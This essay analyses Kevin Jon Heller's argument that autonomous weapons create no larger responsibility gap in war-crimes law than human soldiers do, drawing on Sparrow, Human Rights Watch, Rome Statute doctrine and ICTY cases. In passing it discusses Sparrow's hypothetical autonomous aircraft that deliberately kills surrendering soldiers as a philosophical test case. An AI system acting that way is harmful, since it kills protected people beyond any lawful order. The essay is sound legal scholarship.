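# Kevin Jon Heller on criminal responsibility for autonomous weapons and the "responsibility gap"

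## The responsibility gap argument and Heller's test for it

An autonomous weapon system (AWS) is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. If such a weapon kills civilians unlawfully, it is hard to say whom a court could convict. The operator may have expected it to hit soldiers, the programmer may have finished the software years earlier in another country, and a court cannot imprison the weapon itself. Writers on the subject call this a responsibility gap, meaning that the weapon does what would be a war crime but no human bears responsibility for it. Many opponents of autonomous weapons treat the gap as a reason to ban them.

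Kevin Jon Heller, a scholar of international criminal law, accepts that responsibility gaps will occur but denies that they justify banning autonomous weapons, because human soldiers leave gaps of the same kind. According to his Doughty Street Chambers profile, *Professor Kevin Jon Heller*, he is a professor at the University of Copenhagen, where he works on international law and security in the Centre for Military Studies. The International Criminal Court (ICC) biography *Prof. Kevin Jon Heller* (2024) also lists him as the court's Special Adviser on War Crimes.

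Kevin Jon Heller's argument about responsibility takes up pages 62 to 70 of a much longer article, *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (Harvard National Security Journal, 2023). The article defends autonomous weapon systems (AWS) against the complaint that they are not human. Heller thinks critics compare AWS with an idealized soldier who sees accurately, reasons calmly and does what he meant to do, while real soldiers are biased, stressed and physically limited. He therefore expects AWS eventually to comply better than people do with international humanitarian law (IHL), the law on how to fight an armed conflict, including the duty to spare civilians. The objection he finds most persuasive is that AWS make it easier for a state to go to war by sparing its own soldiers.

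### What a conviction requires

A conviction for a war crime requires both an actus reus (the outward act or result, such as the killing of civilians) and a mens rea (the state of mind that must accompany the act). Four levels of mens rea matter for this debate. A man who shoots his neighbour because he wants him dead acts with intent. A man who bombs an airliner to collect the insurance on its cargo acts with knowledge, because he may not want the passengers to die but is virtually certain that they will. A driver who sees people on a crossing and speeds through anyway, hoping they will jump clear, is reckless. A driver who is reading a message and never notices the crossing is negligent, because he should have seen the risk.

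On Heller's account, a programmer or operator is criminally responsible for what an AWS does if he acted with intent, knowledge or, under some legal rules, recklessness. Negligence is enough only for military commanders, under a special rule about their subordinates' crimes. The machine has no mens rea, as nearly everyone in the debate agrees. So if an AWS kills civilians and the people behind it were at worst negligent, there is an actus reus but usually nobody who can be convicted.

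Moral responsibility is broader than this. Most people would blame the driver with the phone, and most would blame an officer who launched a weapon without reading its test results, whether or not a war crimes court could convict him. A legislature could also make officers criminally responsible for deaths that were not their fault. A gap in criminal responsibility therefore differs from a gap in moral responsibility, and the two best-known versions of the argument start from different gaps.

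### Sparrow's argument

Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University, makes the moral version of the argument in *Killer Robots* (2007). The paper is about future machines that would learn from experience and act for reasons, guided by internal states that work like beliefs and desires. People could not always predict what these machines would do, though their behaviour would not be random. Sparrow was not worried about the weapons of his day, and thought that a cruise missile that finds its own way to a target raised no ethical questions beyond those raised by other long-range weapons.

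Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft bombing a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and want to surrender. He stipulates that this is no mistake. The machine identified the men correctly, had clear orders, and killed them because, say, it calculated that guarding prisoners would be too burdensome. A human pilot who did the same would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asks who should face that charge when the aircraft has no pilot.

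Blaming the programmers would be fair only if they had been negligent, and they might not have been. They may have warned the buyers that the system sometimes attacks the wrong targets, in which case whoever deploys it takes on the risk. More importantly for Sparrow, a system that learns can make choices its makers neither predicted nor encouraged, since that is part of what "autonomous" means. Holding the programmers responsible for those choices would be like holding parents responsible for what their children do after leaving home.

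The commanding officer looks like a better candidate for responsibility, and armed forces prefer to hold him responsible. A gunner accepts the risk that a shell will land off target, and he is responsible when one does. Sparrow concedes that if autonomy meant only unpredictability, the officer who launches an AWS might be in the same position. But armies want these weapons because they are supposed to choose targets well, and a weapon that really chooses its own targets differs in that respect from a stray shell. The officer's orders influence the choice but do not determine it. Sparrow argues that past some point, though he does not claim to know where, holding the officer responsible would mean blaming him for a decision he did not make.

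The last candidate for responsibility is the machine itself. On Sparrow's view, holding someone responsible means regarding them as a fit object of punishment, and he assumes that punishment must make the offender suffer. The suffering must also be such that we would feel we had wronged the machine if it turned out to be innocent. He doubts that any machine will ever meet this standard. If one did, it would be a moral person, and we would have to mourn its destruction as we mourn a soldier's, which would defeat the purpose of sending machines to war. He compares AWS to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to fully control and too immature to be blamed themselves.

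Sparrow needs a further premise to show that the weapon is forbidden, and he finds it in *jus in bello*, the part of just war theory that deals with conduct during a war. He holds that someone must be capable of bearing responsibility for every death that a war causes. He argues that we owe the enemy this respect, since killing without it treats people "like vermin", and that the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who killed them and why. He adds a practical ground: if nobody can identify the people responsible for war crimes, prosecutions become pointless and armies will fight worse wars. An AWS of the kind he describes cannot meet the condition, so he concludes that using it is unethical. He considers letting a state decree that the commanding officer always answers for the machine, but rejects this as unjust to the officer.

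### Human Rights Watch and the treaty talks

The legal version of the argument appears in *Mind the Gap* (2015), a report by the campaigning organisation Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic. It finds gaps in both of the ways international law holds individuals responsible. One is direct responsibility, for one's own part in a crime. Human Rights Watch expects operators and commanders to escape it except in the rare cases where a prosecutor can show that they specifically intended to commit crimes by misusing the weapon and were able to do so. Programmers and manufacturers might not even have foreseen the killing.

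The other route is command responsibility, a commander's criminal responsibility for failing to prevent or punish the crimes of subordinates. Since a robot cannot have the mental state for a crime, there is no subordinate's crime for the commander to prevent. Human Rights Watch also argues that the commander might have no reason to expect the robot's act, or no way to stop it once communications had failed, and that punishing the robot afterwards would make no sense. The organisation does not expect civil lawsuits to fill the gap either, because the military and its contractors have wide immunity in the United States, and compensation does not condemn anyone in the way a criminal sentence does.

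In 2015 Human Rights Watch called for a treaty banning the development, production and use of these weapons. It argued against regulating them instead, partly because regulation would bring accountability problems of its own. Its web page *Killer Robots* still lists accountability among the problems, but the treaty the page supports would "prohibit and restrict" autonomous weapons. In a September 2026 statement, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, the organisation welcomed a draft text that combined prohibitions with regulations. This is a real change, because regulated weapons will still be in use, and on the organisation's 2015 reasoning some of their killings will go unpunished.

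The draft came out of talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 member states decide by consensus. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) called the experts' final text a sufficient foundation for negotiating a treaty. The member states then met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. Farge's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026) reported that around 100 countries wanted legally binding rules soon and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The compromise gives states two years to "elaborate" an international instrument. Some countries had objected to the word "negotiate", according to AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). It is still undecided whether the instrument will be binding. Human Rights Watch's deputy director for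 arms called the result "disappointing", and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. For now, a prosecutor would have to use existing criminal law, which is the law Heller writes about.

### Heller's comparison

Heller, like Human Rights Watch, calls the responsibility gap an "accountability gap". He thinks that to count against autonomous weapons, such gaps "must be larger than the ones that currently exist" when states fight with human soldiers only. If the gaps are equal, accountability gives no reason to prohibit the weapons.

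One of Heller's examples shows why he expects to find responsibility gaps with human soldiers as well as with AWS. A soldier fires at a vehicle that he honestly believes is an enemy tank, but it turns out to be a Red Cross ambulance. He has committed the actus reus of a war crime, but without intent, knowledge or recklessness, so no court can convict him of it. His commander isn't liable either, because there was no crime to prevent or punish. If an AWS makes the same mistake and nobody involved foresaw it, the legal result is the same.

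This is sound as an argument about a ban. A ban on autonomous weapons would not end war, and if soldiers would otherwise carry out the same attacks, the machine's record should be compared with theirs. The comparison also puts the burden on critics to show that machines do worse.

It is less clear what "larger" should measure. Heller later asks whether AWS will make errors of this kind "more often than human soldiers", which suggests a rate. But in the article's last part he accepts that AWS will almost certainly make it easier for states to go to war. If so, AWS could cause fewer unpunishable deaths per attack but more in total, because there would be more attacks. A critic who cares about how many victims go without justice would want the total.

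### Whether the comparison answers Sparrow

Heller presents his test as one for consequentialist objections, which judge a weapon by its results. In note 318 he acknowledges that some critics see the matter as deontological, a question of duty regardless of results, but replies that it is primarily about consequences because soldiers will commit more war crimes if earlier ones go unpunished. Sparrow also gives a consequentialist reason, and Heller's comparison with human soldiers answers it. But Sparrow also says that we owe it to the people we kill that someone can answer for their deaths. If so, the obligation remains even though human soldiers sometimes fail to meet it. Retribution, which Human Rights Watch names alongside deterrence as a purpose of punishment, does not fit Heller's reply well either, because it means punishing the guilty as they deserve for what they have already done.

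The philosopher Vincent Müller, whom Heller quotes, addresses the duty directly. He argues that a technology need not be banned merely because it produces rare killings for which no person is responsible, and that a principle that tolerates no gaps is "untenable in practice". This is hard to dispute, given how many people die by accident in any war. But the principle Müller rejects is stricter than Sparrow's. Sparrow grants that "accidents do happen", and that for some deaths there may be nobody whom one could justly hold responsible. He rules out a weapon whose nature makes it *typically* impossible to hold anyone responsible for the casualties it causes.

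A hypothetical example shows how far the two standards can differ. Suppose that soldiers in a campaign wrongly kill 100 civilians, and that courts could convict someone for 60 of those deaths. Autonomous weapons doing the same job would kill 10, with nobody to convict for any of them. By Heller's standard, if it counts deaths, the gap shrinks from 40 deaths without a possible conviction to 10, and the objection fails. By Sparrow's standard, if nobody is morally responsible for the 10 either, the weapon still breaks the rule. Following the rule would then mean 90 more civilian deaths, which is a lot to accept for the sake of the victims' right to have somebody answer for them.

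Sparrow's later article, *Robots and respect* (2016), defends an ethical case for allowing autonomous targeting, at least in specific settings. He did not drop his opposition to AWS, though. In a passage Heller quotes from the same article, he calls them *mala in se*, evil in themselves, because of how far they violate the respect due to the humanity of our enemies. This objection does not depend on how many people are convicted, so comparing responsibility gaps cannot refute it.

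The surrendering column is a harder case for Heller's comparison. His human parallel is a soldier who makes a mistake, but Sparrow stipulated that his machine made none. The proper human counterpart is a pilot who murders prisoners, and a court could convict him. The machine would then leave a responsibility gap that the pilot does not, so the objection would succeed by Heller's own test. Heller's answer comes from earlier in the article, where he denies that autonomous weapons "decide" anything, since they carry out targeting rules that people gave them. On this view, if a machine bombs men who are surrendering, either somebody set it up to do so and is the suspect, or it malfunctioned or misread the scene and the killing is an accident like the soldier's.

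For existing weapons this seems right, and Sparrow says much the same about the ones he knew. It is less convincing for a system that keeps learning after its makers have finished with it. Its behaviour may still come from its programming in some sense, but the programmers may not have foreseen it, and without foresight they lack the mens rea for a conviction. Heller can call the result an accident, but Sparrow would say that treating such results as accidents is how the responsibility gap arises.

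## When an operator or programmer can be convicted

To convict someone for a killing by an autonomous weapon, a prosecutor must first find a person who did the criminal act. Heller thinks this is easy, since he denies that the weapon decides anything. In his example, the weapon's rule is to aim and fire if the camera image matches an image in the database with a probability above 95%, and otherwise to keep searching. A human decided what kinds of people and objects the weapon would attack, though it can seem to choose because the rule is general and nobody can list every target in advance. *Accountability* (McFarland 2020), a chapter of the book from which Heller takes the premise that the weapon decides nothing, also rejects the idea that autonomy creates an accountability gap.

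### Whose attack it is

In a 2018 paper that Heller quotes, the ICRC objected that autonomy cuts the link between what the user intends and what happens. The user of an ordinary missile picks out a particular vehicle on a particular street corner, whereas the user of an autonomous weapon knows only that it will attack armoured vehicles of a certain type, somewhere within an area, in the next few minutes or hours.

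Heller replies that the same is true of weapons that have existed for decades without ethical objection. A helicopter crew that picks up a sonar contact can drop a Mark 46 torpedo, in service since the early 1960s, and the torpedo will home in on any submarine within its range. The CAPTOR, a deep-water mine from the Cold War, identified Soviet submarines by their sound and fired a torpedo at any that came close enough. Soldiers also fire into areas where they know the enemy is present without knowing the enemy's exact position.

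In *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, part of a symposium on Heller's article, Schwarz and Renic (2025) answer that neither weapon is comparable to the ones that worry critics. They say those weapons will use AI to identify targets from a much broader set of parameters and will attack with much more autonomy. They add that a soldier firing into a treeline still understands what it means to kill a person.

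A mine that detects submarines in deep water has a far simpler task than a drone that searches for fighters in a town. For a prosecutor, this difference matters more in proving the operator's state of mind than in proving the act. The broader the weapon's parameters, the harder it is for the operator to foresee what it will hit, but he still launched the attack.

Gaeta (2024), in *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?*, reaches the same conclusion about the act from the definitions of the crimes. She argues that an attack on civilians resulting from a system failure is still the user's act. The ICC's crime of attacking civilians consists of an act (directing an attack) and a circumstance (that the people attacked are civilians). Whoever sends the weapon out performs the act, even if an algorithm picks the target. If the weapon then fails and attacks civilians, the circumstance is present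 too, and the reason for the failure doesn't affect the actus reus, just as it wouldn't for a missile that veers off course. Bo, in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, another reply in the symposium, cites Gaeta for the view that it is unclear whether such an attack is the user's act, but Gaeta raises that doubt to resolve it.

Under the Rome Statute, the ICC's founding treaty, this crime can be complete even if nobody is hurt. The 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which also defines unlawful attacks, requires death or serious injury, so a prosecutor relying on it must prove what caused the harm. Bo warns that this may be impossible with some opaque AI methods. Proving causation should be manageable against an operator whose weapon fired the shot, but much harder against a developer whose code was one of many influences.

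These definitions are harder to apply to a supervisor who only watches. Suppose an operator sees his drone turn towards a school bus and doesn't press the abort button. Failing to suspend the attack breaches the IHL duty to take precautions, but Opinio Juris' *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) points out that neither the Protocol nor the Rome Statute makes that breach a crime. The prosecutor would have to argue that the operator committed the attack by not stopping it. Most national criminal laws allow this argument where the person had a duty to act, but the Rome Statute has no general rule on omissions. Bo expects such cases to become the norm, since people will increasingly supervise attacks that machines carry out.

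### What the operator knew, and which court is asking

Intent is the easiest case among the three states of mind Heller lists. Someone who sets an autonomous weapon to attack a crowded market commits a war crime just as they would with a rifle, which even Human Rights Watch accepts.

Knowledge is harder to prove. Article 30 of the Rome Statute requires awareness that a result "will occur in the ordinary course of events", which lawyers usually take to mean virtual certainty. An officer who sends a weapon that can't tell civilians from fighters into a crowded town probably meets this standard, but knowing that a weapon has an ordinary error rate isn't enough. If a weapon picks the wrong target in 2% of attacks, an army that launches 500 attacks can expect about ten on the wrong people, and can be practically certain of at least one. But the prosecutor has to charge someone with a particular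 attack, and whoever launched that attack thought it had a 98% chance of going right. In *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025), his reply to the symposium, Heller observes that all weapons have error rates and that armies use them anyway.

Whether recklessness is enough depends on the court. Heller lists it as sufficient in his main text, but in note 325 he concedes that the Rome Statute requires intent and knowledge for every form of responsibility except command responsibility. He also concedes there that recklessness "sometimes" suffices under customary international law, the unwritten law that binds states through their accepted practice. Zamani (2025), in *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability*, also reads Article 30 of the Statute as excluding recklessness, citing the ICC's case against the Congolese militia leader Germain Katanga. Bo cites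 a 2008 decision in the same case for the stricter view that crimes of this type require direct intent. If that means the attacker must want civilians to be the target, even virtual certainty would not be enough at the ICC, and two of Heller's three cases would fail there.

The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, which applied customary law, was less demanding. In 2003 it convicted Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general, over the shelling and sniping of civilians in Sarajevo. According to Gaeta, the judges required intent for the attack itself but only recklessness about whether the victims were civilians. The phrase she quotes from the judgment, that the attacker "should have been aware" of their status, sounds closer to negligence. A Bosnian court took a similar approach in 2009. The ICC's Elements of Crimes, which sets out what prosecutors must prove, requires intent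 on both points. Gaeta finds one exception, which applies only in wars between states. When an attack on a military target does excessive harm to civilians, prosecutors need not prove that the attacker meant to attack civilians.

An officer might launch a drone after his engineers have told him that it sometimes mistakes farm trucks for military ones. If it killed a family, judges following the *Galić* approach could convict him even if he had hoped it would not make that mistake, but the ICC probably could not. The Yugoslavia tribunal closed in 2017, so the broader *Galić* rule now matters mainly in national courts that apply customary international law or have similar domestic laws.

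The ICC's rule probably protects users of autonomous weapons more often than it protects other soldiers. A soldier who murders civilians at close range sees them and means to kill them. The typical culpable user of an autonomous weapon took a risk with a weapon he knew to be imperfect, and the ICC cannot convict him for that. Heller could say that his comparison survives because the rule protects reckless soldiers too, and the difference is one of degree, since artillery crews and drone pilots also take such risks. Still, his claim that direct responsibility works the same way for soldiers and machines is easier to defend under customary international law than under the Rome Statute.

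Bo (2021) considered whether the ICC could solve the problem by punishing recklessness in *Autonomous Weapons and the Responsibility Gap in light of the Mens Rea*. She focused on the crime of attacking civilians, and looked at semi-autonomous weapons and AI that helps people choose targets. A broader reading of the crime would include *dolus eventualis*, a civil-law concept related to recklessness in which someone foresees a result as possible and reconciles himself to it. Bo found that this reading would cover a person who knowingly accepts the risk of killing civilians. But she concluded that even this lower standard would not be met in most situations where people and machines work together, because autonomy changes what the people involved are in a position to know.

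Schwarz and Renic give the example of systems that still require human approval, where staff may authorise up to 80 targets in an hour. At that rate they have 45 seconds for each target and may never form a view about whether a particular one is a civilian, in which case they are not even reckless. Saxon (2016), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law*, expects that it may become impossible to prove any mens rea once weapons act too fast for people to supervise them.

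### Many hands

Even if somebody was guilty, investigators may not be able to tell who. Critics call this the many hands problem. In a passage Heller quotes, Daniele Amoroso and colleagues list the possible suspects: the programmer, the commander in charge, the personnel who deployed or oversaw the weapon, the people who reviewed its legality, the political leaders, the manufacturer and the procurement official. Each of these people can blame the others for what an AWS did, whereas it is usually fairly clear who fired a rifle.

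Heller thinks this objection has some force but that critics exaggerate it. If someone deliberately used the weapon to commit a crime, he finds it hard to imagine that the order or the programming would leave no trace in the system. He relies on SIPRI (2022), a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute report that lists logs and digital trails among the features that could help an investigation. Such records are an advantage over the evidence from a firefight, which may consist of frightened people's memories. But the army that used the weapon will usually hold the logs. Logs are also better evidence of what someone did than of what he believed, unless they record, for example, that he opened a test report or dismissed a warning.

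Heller admits that knowledge and recklessness are harder to prove when the weapon is unpredictable, but he argues that courts routinely infer these states of mind from circumstantial evidence and that autonomous weapons have a "predictable unpredictability". An operator who knows that a weapon has behaved unpredictably, especially in a way that violated IHL, and keeps using it can hardly claim ignorance.

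That is persuasive about an operator who knows what happened the first time. But *I Plead Ignorance*, an article in the journal International Law Studies, shows that the law rewards users for not finding out. It models how a user's state of mind changes after he hears of an earlier incident and then does or doesn't look into it. Users who skip the inquiry are better placed to avoid criminal liability, which gives them a reason to neglect monitoring their weapons and analysing what happened after a battle. Also, an operator who knows that his weapon sometimes misbehaves knows of a risk, not a virtual certainty, so the argument from predictable unpredictability mostly proves recklessness, which is not enough for a conviction at the ICC.

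Heller's best reply is that one guilty person is enough to avoid a responsibility gap. If ten people worked on a weapon and only one knew it would attack civilians, that person can still be convicted. On this view, involving more people may even help the prosecution, because it raises the chance that one of them knew.

Bo worries that courts will convict the wrong person. She cites research on aviation accidents in which pilots continued to be blamed even as automated systems took over more of the flying. Something similar may be happening on the roads. Gaeta describes the conviction of a Tesla driver whose car, on Autopilot, ran a red light near Los Angeles in 2019 and killed two people, though Tesla tells drivers to stay alert. In principle, Heller's rule would not permit scapegoating, because the one guilty person must have had the required state of mind. Whether courts would be that careful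 is unknown, because nobody had yet prosecuted a war crime committed with an AWS when Bo wrote. Heller's 2025 reply to her covers accuracy, human judgement and human-machine teams, but does not answer her points about criminal law.

### The police uniforms

Heller illustrates his one-guilty-person argument with a weapon that mistakes police uniforms for military ones and kills a group of policemen, who are normally civilians under IHL. The officer who activated the weapon did not know that it couldn't tell the uniforms apart, but the programmer who had designed the software and tested its object recognition did. Heller concludes that a court could not convict the officer but could convict the programmer for aiding and abetting, so there is no responsibility gap.

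But aiding and abetting means helping somebody else commit a crime, and in this example nobody else commits one. The officer made an honest mistake, and the weapon cannot commit crimes. Courts can convict an accomplice whose principal has died or escaped, but they still have to find that a principal committed the crime. Heller himself relies on a similar point when he argues that a commander isn't criminally responsible when his soldier mistakes an ambulance for a tank. The programmer knew about the flaw, but his knowledge doesn't make the officer's mistake a crime.

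A prosecutor at the ICC would also have to prove purpose, because Article 25(3)(c) of the Rome Statute covers a person who assists a crime "for the purpose of facilitating" it. Heller's programmer knew of a defect, but nothing in the example suggests that he wanted policemen to die. He may have been lazy, or afraid of missing a deadline. The Yugoslavia tribunal required only that an accomplice know his conduct would assist the crime. Under that standard, the prosecutor would not have to prove purpose but would still have no principal whose crime the programmer assisted.

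The programmer may also have done his work years before the war. Gaeta argues that this puts programmers, in principle, outside the law of war crimes, because a war crime must be connected with an armed conflict and they usually work in peacetime, with no particular conflict in view. Bo (2024), in *Are Programmers in or out of Control?*, disagrees. As Gaeta summarises her argument, programmers partly decide how a weapon will comply with IHL, and they keep this control while others are using it, so they could be responsible if they were able to foresee the risk of a crime. Bo's view seems more plausible for a programmer who updates the recognition software during the war, knowing where the army is using it, than for one who left the company long before. Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol also requires states to check whether new weapons are lawful. Gaeta suggests that if this duty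 bound the individuals who develop and review the weapons too, a serious breach might make them criminally responsible, though she says the idea needs more study.

A better charge for Heller's example might be perpetration through another person, which Article 25(3)(a) of the Rome Statute covers whether or not that other person is criminally responsible. The textbook case is a doctor who gives a nurse a syringe of poison and tells her it is medicine. The doctor is guilty of murder when the nurse gives the injection, and English-speaking lawyers call the nurse an innocent agent. IEET's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* recommends looking to such doctrines about people who act through others, and points to work by the legal scholar Neha Jain. Jain (2016), in *Autonomous weapons systems*, doubts that any single account of responsibility will cover everyone involved with an AWS, and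 suggests thinking of "a web of overlapping chains of responsibility", some criminal and some civil.

This charge solves the problem of the missing principal. The officer takes the place of the nurse, so the officer's innocence no longer matters, and nobody has to pretend that the weapon is a "person". But Heller's programmer lacks the doctor's control over what happens to the victims. The doctor chose the patient and deceived the nurse, while the programmer did not decide whether or where anyone would launch the weapon, and Heller doesn't say that the programmer hid the flaw from anyone. The programmer may have reported it without the report reaching the officer.

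The programmer's state of mind is also a problem. He knew that the weapon could not distinguish the uniforms, but not necessarily that it would kill policemen, since that depended on whether it met any. Under the Rome Statute, this looks like recklessness at most. Recklessness is more likely to be enough under customary international law, but that law less clearly recognises perpetration through an innocent person.

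The programmer would be easier to convict if he knew that the army was about to send the weapon into a town where police stand at every crossroads, and falsified the test results so that the officer would use it. He would then have something like the doctor's control, and he would be virtually certain that policemen would die. A prosecutor would have a good case against him, at least if the ICC does not require that he wanted them dead. In Heller's version, which lacks these facts, there may be nobody to convict even though somebody knew about the defect. The programmer might still be liable under other law. Bo's chapter on programmers also discusses manslaughter and negligent homicide under national law, in connection with self-driving cars. The Asser Institute, where she works, reports her view that civil, product or state liability may often suit autonomous systems better than criminal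 law.

Heller could fairly reply that armies without autonomous weapons have the same difficulty. Suppose an intelligence analyst gives an unsuspecting pilot the coordinates of a police station and calls it a barracks. The pilot is innocent, so the analyst can't be his accomplice. But if the analyst knows what the building is, he is much easier to convict through the innocent pilot, because he knows whom the bomb will kill and acts during the war. The programmer knows only that his software has a weakness. Someone else decides later, perhaps in a war that has not started yet, whether to use the weapon near policemen.

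## When a commander or civilian superior can be convicted

If a prosecutor cannot convict the operator or the programmer, the next suspects are their superiors. A commander who orders an unlawful attack is directly responsible for it. A commander who gave no such order may still be guilty through command responsibility. Because negligence can be enough for that, command responsibility seems a natural way to address careless use of autonomous weapons.

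### What Article 28 requires

To convict a superior under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, an ICC prosecutor must first prove that a subordinate committed a crime. The superior must also have had effective control over that subordinate, meaning the material ability to prevent or punish the crime. Rank alone does not prove such control. In the case of Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese militia leader, the ICC's trial judges listed signs of control such as the power to issue orders and have them obeyed, to discipline or remove fighters, and to send them into battle and withdraw them.

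The next element is the superior's state of mind, which the Statute defines differently for military commanders and civilians. A military commander must have known, or "should have known", that his forces were committing or about to commit crimes. A civilian superior must have known or "consciously disregarded information which clearly indicated" this, and Heller equates such disregard with recklessness. A colonel who never asks why prisoners keep dying in his camp may be guilty, but a company director who never asks probably isn't, unless he ignored clear reports that reached him.

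Buchan and Tsagourias explain in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility* (2020) that the ICC is harder on military commanders than the Yugoslavia tribunal (ICTY) was. The ICTY required that the commander had some information that put him on notice, whereas under the ICC's standard a commander has a duty to seek out such information. But the ICC is more lenient than customary law toward operators, because it generally does not punish their recklessness and customary law sometimes does.

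Finally, the superior must have failed to take the necessary and reasonable measures in his power to prevent or repress the crimes, or to report them to the authorities. What is reasonable depends on the circumstances. The ICC's appeal judges, who acquitted Bemba in 2018, held that a court must consider the difficulties of a commander far from his troops. Article 28 also requires a causal link between the crimes and the superior's failure to exercise proper control.

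### Whether a weapon can be a subordinate

If an autonomous weapon counted as a subordinate, Article 28 might close much of the responsibility gap. A court could convict a commander who should have known that his drone would attack civilians, even if no human had wanted or foreseen the attack.

Buchan and Tsagourias defend this idea for autonomous cyber weapons, software that finds and attacks its own targets. Their example is Stuxnet, a computer worm that got into Iran's Natanz nuclear plant, found the Siemens controllers that ran the centrifuges, and made the centrifuges spin until many broke. It did this without any contact with its operators. Buchan and Tsagourias argue that a commander's relationship with such a weapon "resembles and replicates" his relationship with soldiers, who also make their own decisions within a system of orders. He can give the weapon instructions, restrict it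 to certain networks, monitor it and withdraw it.

They do not think a commander always has effective control, though. One who receives live reports and can abort an attack probably does. Effective control is doubtful when a weapon acts too fast for him to follow or works inside a sealed network, and absent when it goes rogue. So even on their view, command responsibility is least reliable for the most autonomous weapons, which worry critics most.

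Spadaro (2023), in *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, rejects the analogy between autonomous weapons and subordinates. Several of the signs of control in the Bemba case, such as promotion, discipline and shared ideology, make sense only for people. Others, such as the power to withdraw a weapon or limit where it operates, apply to every weapon an army owns, including missiles, which no one considers subordinates. Commanders train soldiers on the assumption that they have common sense and a basic morality, and can threaten them with punishment if training fails, but neither method works on a machine.

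Spadaro's other objection is that a subordinate must have satisfied every element of a crime, including the mental one, and a machine has no guilty mind. This seems decisive under present law. Heller names Buchan and Tsagourias among the few legal scholars who think an autonomous weapon can have mens rea, and without that premise a commander's control over the weapon makes no difference. Their account still usefully describes what a careful commander does. He makes sure the weapon has been tested, learns its limits, has defects repaired and takes it out of service if they cannot be repaired quickly. Spadaro also thinks the doctrine helps to define a superior's duties to prevent war crimes.

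### The negligent commander with innocent subordinates

Heller agrees with critics that the machine is not a subordinate, but he thinks they make too much of this, because the people who operate it are subordinates. If an operator commits a war crime with an autonomous weapon, his commander is responsible on the same terms as if the operator had used a rifle. The commander is not responsible under Article 28 if nobody who programmed or operated the weapon committed a crime, just as he would not be if a soldier made an honest mistake.

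A commander's liability can therefore depend, strangely, on what his operator knew. Suppose a colonel receives a test report showing that his new drones mistake ambulances for troop carriers. He never reads it, and his operators never learn of the defect. One of them launches a drone, which destroys an ambulance. The colonel should have known about the danger, had control over the operator and could have grounded the drones. A court still cannot convict him under Article 28, because the operator did not commit a crime. If the operator had known about the defect and used it to destroy the ambulance on purpose, the court might convict the colonel for leaving the same report unread.

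A prosecutor can therefore use the negligence rule only when somebody else is guilty of more than negligence. A careless commander can escape conviction because his operators know little about their weapons, and the ICC has no other charge that fits. If he hides the report from them because he wants ambulances destroyed, a prosecutor can charge him directly with committing the crime through innocent people.

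In a footnote, Heller allows for a "rare exception" where the operator was aware that the machine might malfunction. But such an operator is reckless at most, so at the ICC he would probably still not have committed a crime for which his commander could be held responsible.

Heller mainly replies that none of this is unique to autonomous weapons. A colonel who doesn't read a warning that his maps are out of date also escapes conviction if his gunners innocently shell a hospital. Heller says the objection works only if critics can show that commanders are more likely to be held responsible for soldiers' war crimes than for war crimes by the operators of autonomous weapons.

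This test leaves out part of the problem because it compares only cases in which somebody has committed a war crime. Critics fear that autonomous weapons will kill civilians without anyone committing one. Command responsibility grew out of cases like the 1945 trial of the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita, which Zamani describes as a turning point because it held a commander responsible for atrocities he had failed to prevent. Troops who murder prisoners have the guilty minds that a war crime requires, so their negligent commander risks conviction. If a machine replaces the troops and kills the prisoners because of a software fault, the commander may be just as negligent without facing that risk. But the machine may also kill far fewer prisoners. Heller's argument then depends on how often machines and soldiers make mistakes, which the law of command responsibility cannot settle.

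### What the Orić case decided

Critics also say that the many hands problem could protect commanders. If nobody can tell which programmer or operator committed a crime, it may be unclear whose commander should have prevented it. Heller answers with the ICTY's case against Naser Orić, who commanded Bosnian Muslim forces in Srebrenica. Guards and outsiders had murdered and beaten Serb detainees there in 1992 and 1993. According to the passage Heller quotes, a prosecutor does not have to identify the perpetrators by name if they belonged to a unit or group under the superior's control.

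This passage is from paragraph 311 of the trial judgment (ICTY 2006). Heller's footnote gives that judgment's date, 30 June 2006, but attributes the passage to the Appeals Chamber. The trial judges convicted Orić and sentenced him to two years in prison. The Appeals Chamber found him not guilty on 3 July 2008 (ICTY, *Case Information Sheet*).

The reasons for the acquittal matter for Heller's argument. The ICTY (2008) held on appeal that a prosecutor must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the accused's subordinate was himself criminally responsible. The trial judges had not found that the killers were Orić's subordinates. They relied instead on the military police, who held the detainees and whose commander, Atif Krdžić, was under Orić's control. But they never explained what made Krdžić criminally responsible. They found that his absence from the prison "coincided" with more killings, which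 did not show that his absence had a substantial effect on the killings.

The prosecution defended the conviction by arguing that unnamed military policemen had aided the crimes, and that their membership in the unit was enough to identify them. The Appeals Chamber answered that no matter how precisely a court must identify the culprits, "their existence as such must be established". The Trial Chamber had not found that any other military policeman, named or unnamed, took part.

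The appeal judges left open how precisely a prosecutor must identify the guilty subordinate, but they did not reject the rule Heller quotes. The trial judges had cited earlier ICTY decisions to support it. Heller can still use the rule, though it has less authority than his footnote suggests.

However, the rule only excuses the prosecutor from naming a guilty person, and he must still prove that there was one. This is easy when a prisoner has been beaten to death in a cell, because somebody must have beaten him, but when a drone destroys a bus, everyone who worked on the drone may be innocent. The prosecutor would need evidence of what an unidentified person knew or wanted, such as an unsigned message ordering a change to the target list. Without such evidence, showing that all the programmers worked under one commander is not enough to convict that commander.

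### What a first incident proves

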